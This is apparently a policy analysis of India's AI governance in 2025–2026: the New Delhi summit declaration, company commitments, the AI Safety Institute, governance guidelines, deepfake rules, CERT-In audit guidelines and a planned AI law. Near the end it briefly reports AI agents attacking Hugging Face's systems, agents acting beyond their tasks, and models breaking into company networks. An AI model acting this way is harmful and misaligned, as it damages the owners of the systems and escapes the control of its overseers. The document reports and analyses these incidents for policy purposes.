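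India accepted the older vocabulary both before and after the summit. In July 2024 it hosted ministers from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group. Their declaration, GPAI (2024), refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and acknowledges risks from advanced AI. In July 2026, five months after the summit, India told the United Nations that it wants AI to be "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive". The omission in between looks more like a concession or preference in one negotiation than a settled Indian objection to the word.

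### Who endorsed it

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the declaration, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Early reports gave lower numbers because governments kept joining. When the declaration came out on 21 February, a day later than expected, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations, which matches Nolan's total of 88. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total to 91, and one more country must have joined after that. In one place, Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

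The breadth of the list is an achievement for Indian diplomacy. The list includes Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and the United States and China. Britain and the United States had refused to sign in Paris in 2025. Britain's change of position is odder than the American one, because its complaint then was about national security, which the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention.

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, all except Nigeria and Turkey endorsed the New Delhi text. These 26 governments had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023, but the declaration they endorsed in 2026 does not contain the word "risk". Although they did not withdraw the earlier warning, all of them, not only the host, are responsible for leaving it out.

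### What companies promised in Seoul and New Delhi

The Seoul commitments are about dangerous capabilities. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, a company assesses its frontier models for severe risks, including before release. It sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and describes the safeguards that will keep its models below them. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is enough. Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

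The New Delhi commitments are about how AI is used and how useful it is. Companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that governments can judge the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen testing of their models in under-represented languages and cultures.

The Seoul and New Delhi commitments address different risks, so neither set replaces the other. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that discovers its unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent should compare the result with its risk threshold, add safeguards, and hold the model back if they fail. The New Delhi commitments do not cover this case. They do call for the kind of test that would reveal that a model gives sound medical advice in English but dangerous advice in Marathi. The Seoul text does not mention languages.

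A promise to test in more languages also has some value for safety in the narrower sense, since safeguards built for English can fail in other languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the New Delhi text the first of its kind to include a clear, though non-binding, requirement for multilingual evaluation, and credited years of research and advocacy for it. Ministers at the earlier Seoul summit had already recognised a need for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity.

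Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, among them Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Singh and colleagues count thirteen in New Delhi. Between them, their essay and Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* name ten:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had also signed in Seoul
- the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket

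Two other companies declined. Singh and Ravindran discuss the refusals without naming the companies, and no published report appears to name them. Ravindran said the refusals "unfortunately sidetracked" the process, although the organisers had kept the guarantees they asked for "lightweight".

The Seoul promises have produced public documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a non-profit that tests frontier models, records that four more companies joined later and that twelve had published safety policies at the time of its count. These policies can be weak, and the companies choose their own thresholds, but outsiders can read and criticise them. Accounts of the New Delhi commitments mention no deadline or standard format. Without a common format, one company might classify a task as "coding" and another as "professional work", so a labour ministry could not add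 up their figures. Companies would also be reporting on their own products, and they have an interest in showing that people use them well.

### The charge that India sidelined safety

Mark Brakel is the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. He told Nolan that delegates had talked privately, and more urgently than before, about risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control", but complained that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worked on AI safety, was more positive. He called it "a good sign" that companies had made any commitments, but hoped these would lead to "binding international agreements whereby governments ensure the safety of their peoples".

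Perrigo (2026) reports in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the summit's stage that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said there that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. Perrigo also observed that the company commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts on AI risk.

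According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections" and said that AI in India contributes to mass surveillance. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions of lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effects on artists.

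### India's reply

Ravindran mainly argues that the Global South's largest gains from AI come from deploying it in basic health care, education and government services. A competent medical chatbot can do more for people without a doctor than for people who have one. Ravindran considers existential risk a fine topic for countries that don't rely on AI for basic services, but thinks it would have been wrong to start with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI." Ravindran also regards trust as broader than safety and counts job displacement as a safety issue, which would make the usage data part of the subject.

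Some outsiders liked the change of tone. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that the summit had made it "credible to talk about happiness, welfare, and flourishing".

The argument about deployment is a good reason to put benefits first, but it only weakly supports leaving out frontier risks. The Bletchley Declaration also began with opportunities, and it still covered frontier risks. The figure of 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, came without a source and was probably rhetorical. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the danger is thousands of times greater.

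Ravindran also said that "more than 60 percent, I would say" of the summit's events and discussions concerned "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's notes to the interview change this to 60% on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", omitting "access". Because Ravindran's estimate includes access and collaboration, it could be correct even if only a small minority of sessions were about safety. Establishing the real share would require classifying the full programme. The estimate also doesn't answer Brakel's complaint, which was about the official outcome. Brakel agrees that people at the summit discussed the risks.

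### Where the disagreement lies

The critics prioritize different harms. A paragraph on loss of control would have addressed part of Brakel's complaint but none of Amnesty's. India's emphasis on deployment answers Brakel's complaint better than it answers Amnesty's, because surveillance is a harm of deployment. A government that prioritizes using AI in public services has even more reason to discuss how those services might affect citizens' rights.

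Russell and Ravindran differ over whether voluntary measures are enough for now. Ravindran thinks light promises are what companies and governments will accept, and the American position supports this: Michael Kratsios, the White House official at the summit, said "We totally reject global governance of AI." But none of the earlier summits produced binding rules either. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, included a comment from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. The New Delhi commitments are as voluntary as Seoul's, but they are weaker on frontier risk because of what they cover.

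It is also unclear how much countries without frontier developers can do about frontier risk. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". If Leicht is right, a stronger declaration would have changed little. Ravindran suggested that India could use access to its large market as leverage. That market matters to at least one frontier developer, since Anthropic said at the summit that India had become its second-largest.

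Countries can also limit the damage from models they don't control. By June 2026, Ravindran was calling AI's new ability to find and exploit software flaws "an alarming development if we are complacent". Ravindran urged India to use existing frontier models to patch its software before attackers could strike, and acknowledged that India's own models might not be able to do this "because we did not focus on this at the beginning".

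## The AI Safety Institute and India's rules on AI, 2025 to December 2026

India announced a safety institute a year before it hosted the summit. At the end of January 2025, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said the IndiaAI Mission would set one up under its Safe and Trusted AI pillar. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would use Indian datasets, fit its research to the country's social and linguistic diversity, and follow a hub-and-spoke model.

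In this model, a central office (the hub) sets the direction, and universities, research bodies and companies (the spokes) do the work in their own laboratories. The spokes were to take up projects under the pillar, so the thirteen grants are the closest thing the institute has to a research programme. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is a single government body whose own staff test frontier models, some of them before release.

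Spokes suit much of the research India wants. A linguist in Guwahati can write test questions in Assamese that a laboratory in Delhi could not, and the hub doesn't have to hire anyone. The design is weaker when speed and secrecy matter. If a developer gave the Indian government two weeks to test whether an unreleased model could break into a power company's network, the hub would have to find a spoke with the right specialists, free them from teaching and persuade the developer to trust a university with the model. A hub with its own dozen testers could start on the first day, so permanent staff at the centre probably matter more than the number of spokes.

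### Does the institute exist?

Officials have given different answers on whether the AI Safety Institute has been set up. In November 2025 S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, wrote in the foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* that the Mission "has instituted the AI Safety Institute". In February 2026 a document from the government's press office, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), listed the institute among the new bodies that the Guidelines recommend, but also called for "adequate resources" for it, as if it already existed. Business Standard reported that on 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, still described the institute's formal constitution as a future step. Six days earlier the Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

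Shrivastava's remark is the best evidence because it is recent and comes from the official who runs the programme. It implies that in October 2026 the institute had a name and a set of grants but had not been formally set up. No announcement that it had been set up appears to have followed by early December.

The institute also does not appear to have published any tests of frontier models under its own name. The closest India has come is MeitY's trial of Inspect India Evals on five openly available models, none of them at the frontier.

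### The AI Governance Guidelines

The Guidelines, which a committee under Balaraman Ravindran drafted, came out on 5 November 2025 with the subtitle "Enabling Safe and Trusted AI Innovation". The committee adapted their seven sutras from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India:

- **Trust is the Foundation:** without trust, people will not adopt AI widely enough to benefit from it.
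- **People First:** humans should keep final control of AI systems "as far as possible".
- **Innovation over Restraint:** responsible innovation comes before caution, other things being equal.
- **Fairness & Equity:** developers should test systems for discrimination, especially against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability:** responsibility depends on a company's function, the risk of harm and the care it took.
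- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get explanations they can follow.
- **Safety, Resilience & Sustainability:** systems should detect anomalies, give early warning and use resources sparingly.

The third sutra is milder than its title because it applies only with "all other things being equal", and they are not equal when a system could do serious harm. The committee did not say how much risk would outweigh the benefits, so regulators will have to decide case by case.

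Under the Guidelines, India generally regulates the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The committee held that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the risks, such as fraud with a cloned voice. It considered a separate AI law "not needed given the current assessment of risks", though it expected some amendments. Each sector's regulator would apply the law in its own field. The telecom regulator has begun to do this. On 30 October 2026, it released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems, which *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) treats as a roadmap for AI governance in India.

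Under this arrangement, no sector regulator has an obvious duty to test a general-purpose model that can help an attacker break into networks, since such a model is neither a banking product nor a telecom product. The institute is the only body in the plan whose role would naturally include that testing.

Most of what the Guidelines add to existing law is voluntary for companies. The committee asked companies to adopt codes and standards, publish reports on the risks of their systems and give people a way to complain. It advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary, but expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matures. PIB concedes that the current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability".

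The *techno-legal approach* is meant to supply part of what is missing by building legal requirements into the technology. For instance, a law might require a company to remove someone's data on request, and a machine unlearning tool would remove it from a trained model. The government includes machine unlearning, algorithmic auditing and automated bias detection among its techno-legal solutions, and the pillar's first round of grants covers all three. The approach therefore depends on tools that the pillar has mostly not yet delivered. IIT Jodhpur's unlearning method, FADE, is public, but its makers did not test it on removing one person's data, which a privacy law would require.

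The domestic policy is more explicit about severe risks than the declaration India negotiated at the summit. PIB's summary of the Guidelines, published the day before the summit opened, lists "loss of control over AI systems" among the dangers and recommends mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors.

MeitY has since created one of the main bodies the committee proposed, or a close equivalent. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), set up earlier in 2026, as an inter-ministerial body that coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators. The committee gave this job to its proposed "AI Governance Group", so the AIGEG is probably that group with an economic brief added.

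| Body | Role in the Guidelines | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Coordinate policy across government | Exists, apparently as the AIGEG |
| Technology & Policy Expert Committee | Give the group expert advice | Unclear |
| AI Safety Institute | Research, draft standards, test methods, advice to regulators | Announced in January 2025; not formally constituted as of October 2026 |
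| Sector regulators | Enforce the law in their own fields | Existed already; some are writing AI guidelines |

### The duty to label and remove synthetic media

The clearest binding duties concern deepfakes. India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026, and the government explained the changes to parliament in July. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that intermediaries, which are services that host or carry other people's posts, must use technical measures against unlawful synthetic content. They must also ensure that lawful AI-generated content has a clear label and traceable metadata, which is information attached to a file that helps show where it came from. The amendments give intermediaries three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government.

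The penalty for an intermediary that breaks the rules is losing the protection of Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which shields it from liability for its users' posts. Suppose someone uploads a fake video in which a bank's chairman recommends a fraudulent investment. Normally a victim could sue the uploader but not the platform. If the platform had ignored the labelling rules, the victim could sue it too, though a court would still have to find it liable under some other law. India Briefing's *Deepfake Governance in India* (2026) notes that companies may also face claims over deepfakes under consumer protection and intellectual property law.

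It is unclear how far this applies to the companies that make the generators. The government told parliament that a chatbot or other AI service counts as an intermediary only if its functions fit the definition. A company whose model writes the answer itself may not qualify. It would then have no Section 79 protection to lose, but it might also avoid the duties that come with that protection.

The technology is also less reliable than the rules require. A screenshot can strip the metadata from an image, and automatic detectors produce many false alarms when most of the clips they check are real. Because platforms have three hours to act and risk losing their legal protection, they have a reason to remove doubtful clips, including satire and genuine footage.

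### Do the AI audit guidelines bind anyone?

On 4 November 2026 the national cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), issued guidelines on AI security audits. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), an organisation first classifies each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. The classification depends on how severe an incident would be, how much the system decides by itself, how sensitive and exposed its data are, and whether the damage could be undone. By these criteria an assistant that proposes meeting times would probably be low risk, while an agent that moves money between customers' accounts would be high or critical.

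The tiers differ in how deep and frequent the audits are and in how independent the auditor is. Every audit covers nine domains, including data quality and privacy, model risk, bias and explainability. The pillar covers the same subjects, so the guidelines could create a market for its tools. Organisations should also be able to trace training data, prompts and system changes, and should keep logs for 180 days and report AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

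Most of CERT-In's AI security audit guidelines are probably not binding, although the coverage uses the word "must". According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), the document doesn't cite a legal provision, set a starting date or specify any consequence for organisations that ignore it. CERT-In also says, according to the same report, that small firms get no exemptions from the requirements for high-risk and critical systems, which is hard to enforce without a penalty. CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists the guidelines separately from its Directions under Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, which are binding.

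Two of the duties are already law, because CERT-In's Directions of April 2022 require organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours and to keep their logs for 180 days. A bank that conceals an attack on its AI system is therefore breaking the law, but it can probably skip the bias audit legally unless its regulator demands one.

### From no pause to a promised law

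The government's position on legislation changed during 2026. In December 2025 it told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. By July 2026 Krishnan, who had signed the foreword to the Guidelines, was saying that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but that India might need a dedicated AI law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

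In September, after researchers at leading AI companies publicly warned of catastrophe, reporters asked whether India would slow down. Ministry sources saw no reason to pause research because India was "not at the frontier end of it", according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They added that the duty to report cyber incidents already covered AI agents that act beyond their tasks, and that the ministry was tightening this duty. A few days earlier, Vaishnaw had said that regulation was necessary, and that it is easier to imagine how to make nuclear technology safe than how to make AI safe.

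Events abroad then moved the discussion towards frontier models. On 7 October Shrivastava argued for proper regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's release of Mythos, a powerful model with tightly restricted access, and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Shrivastava also wanted India to help write safety rules, after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents.

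The next day Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within 30 days. He said in Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) that the most important point was "safety related to AI use", and he dwelt on deepfakes. But he also said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the regulating. On 23 October he went further, saying in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he gave no reason for the change and no draft obligations.

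A law would not contradict the Guidelines, whose case against one rested on the current assessment of risks. But it would come earlier than in the committee's action plan, which put new laws for emerging risks in the long term, after common standards and a working national database of AI incidents.

The ministry had not published the paper when the 30 days ended on 7 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation alongside worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That announcement came four weeks after the deadline, so it can't explain why the ministry missed it, though it may be a good reason to revise a draft. Advanced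 models will also keep developing. A consultation paper isn't binding, so the ministry could have published one with its questions about frontier models still open.

### An institute with staff, or industry in the lead

The government's case for leaving much of the work to industry is that Indian developers mostly build applications, and that the harms citizens meet today, such as fraud and unfair decisions, occur where companies and government departments use AI. A bank knows its own lending system better than any central laboratory could, and the Reserve Bank already supervises the bank. Licences and approvals would also cost a start-up proportionally more than Google. On this view, India gets more safety per rupee from sector rules, audits and a few technical standards than from testing models that other countries build and that India cannot change.

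The argument works well for a lending model but badly for an attack from outside. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that CERT-In warned in October that AI models and agents had broken into companies' networks, and that most of the companies did not know. A company that doesn't know about a breach cannot report it within six hours, however willing it is to regulate itself. Being behind the frontier did not protect the networks in India either. Testing frontier models would not have repaired them, but CERT-In could learn from the tests which kinds of attack to expect next.

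Advocates of a full institute also worry about who sets the standards. According to the caption of the Hindustan Times opinion piece, if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world". Mayank Vatsa similarly complains about the lack of Indian benchmarks. The government's plans create further work for such a body. Auditors need agreed tests, and the telecom and financial regulators would waste money if each developed its own. Vaishnaw has also said that only companies on an approved list may bid for government AI projects. If companies had to pass safety tests to join the list, they would have a commercial reason to be safe, but somebody would have to design and run the tests.

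Hardware is a smaller obstacle than access to unreleased models. The Mission has more than 38,000 processors available, at an average of about ₹115 an hour each. At that price, the pillar's entire budget of ₹20.46 crore would rent around 200 of them for a year. That is enough for a great deal of testing on openly available models, but it would leave nothing for salaries. Access to unreleased models depends on developers' consent. India can offer developers a large market in return, but they would first want to know which team would receive the model and how that team would keep it secure.
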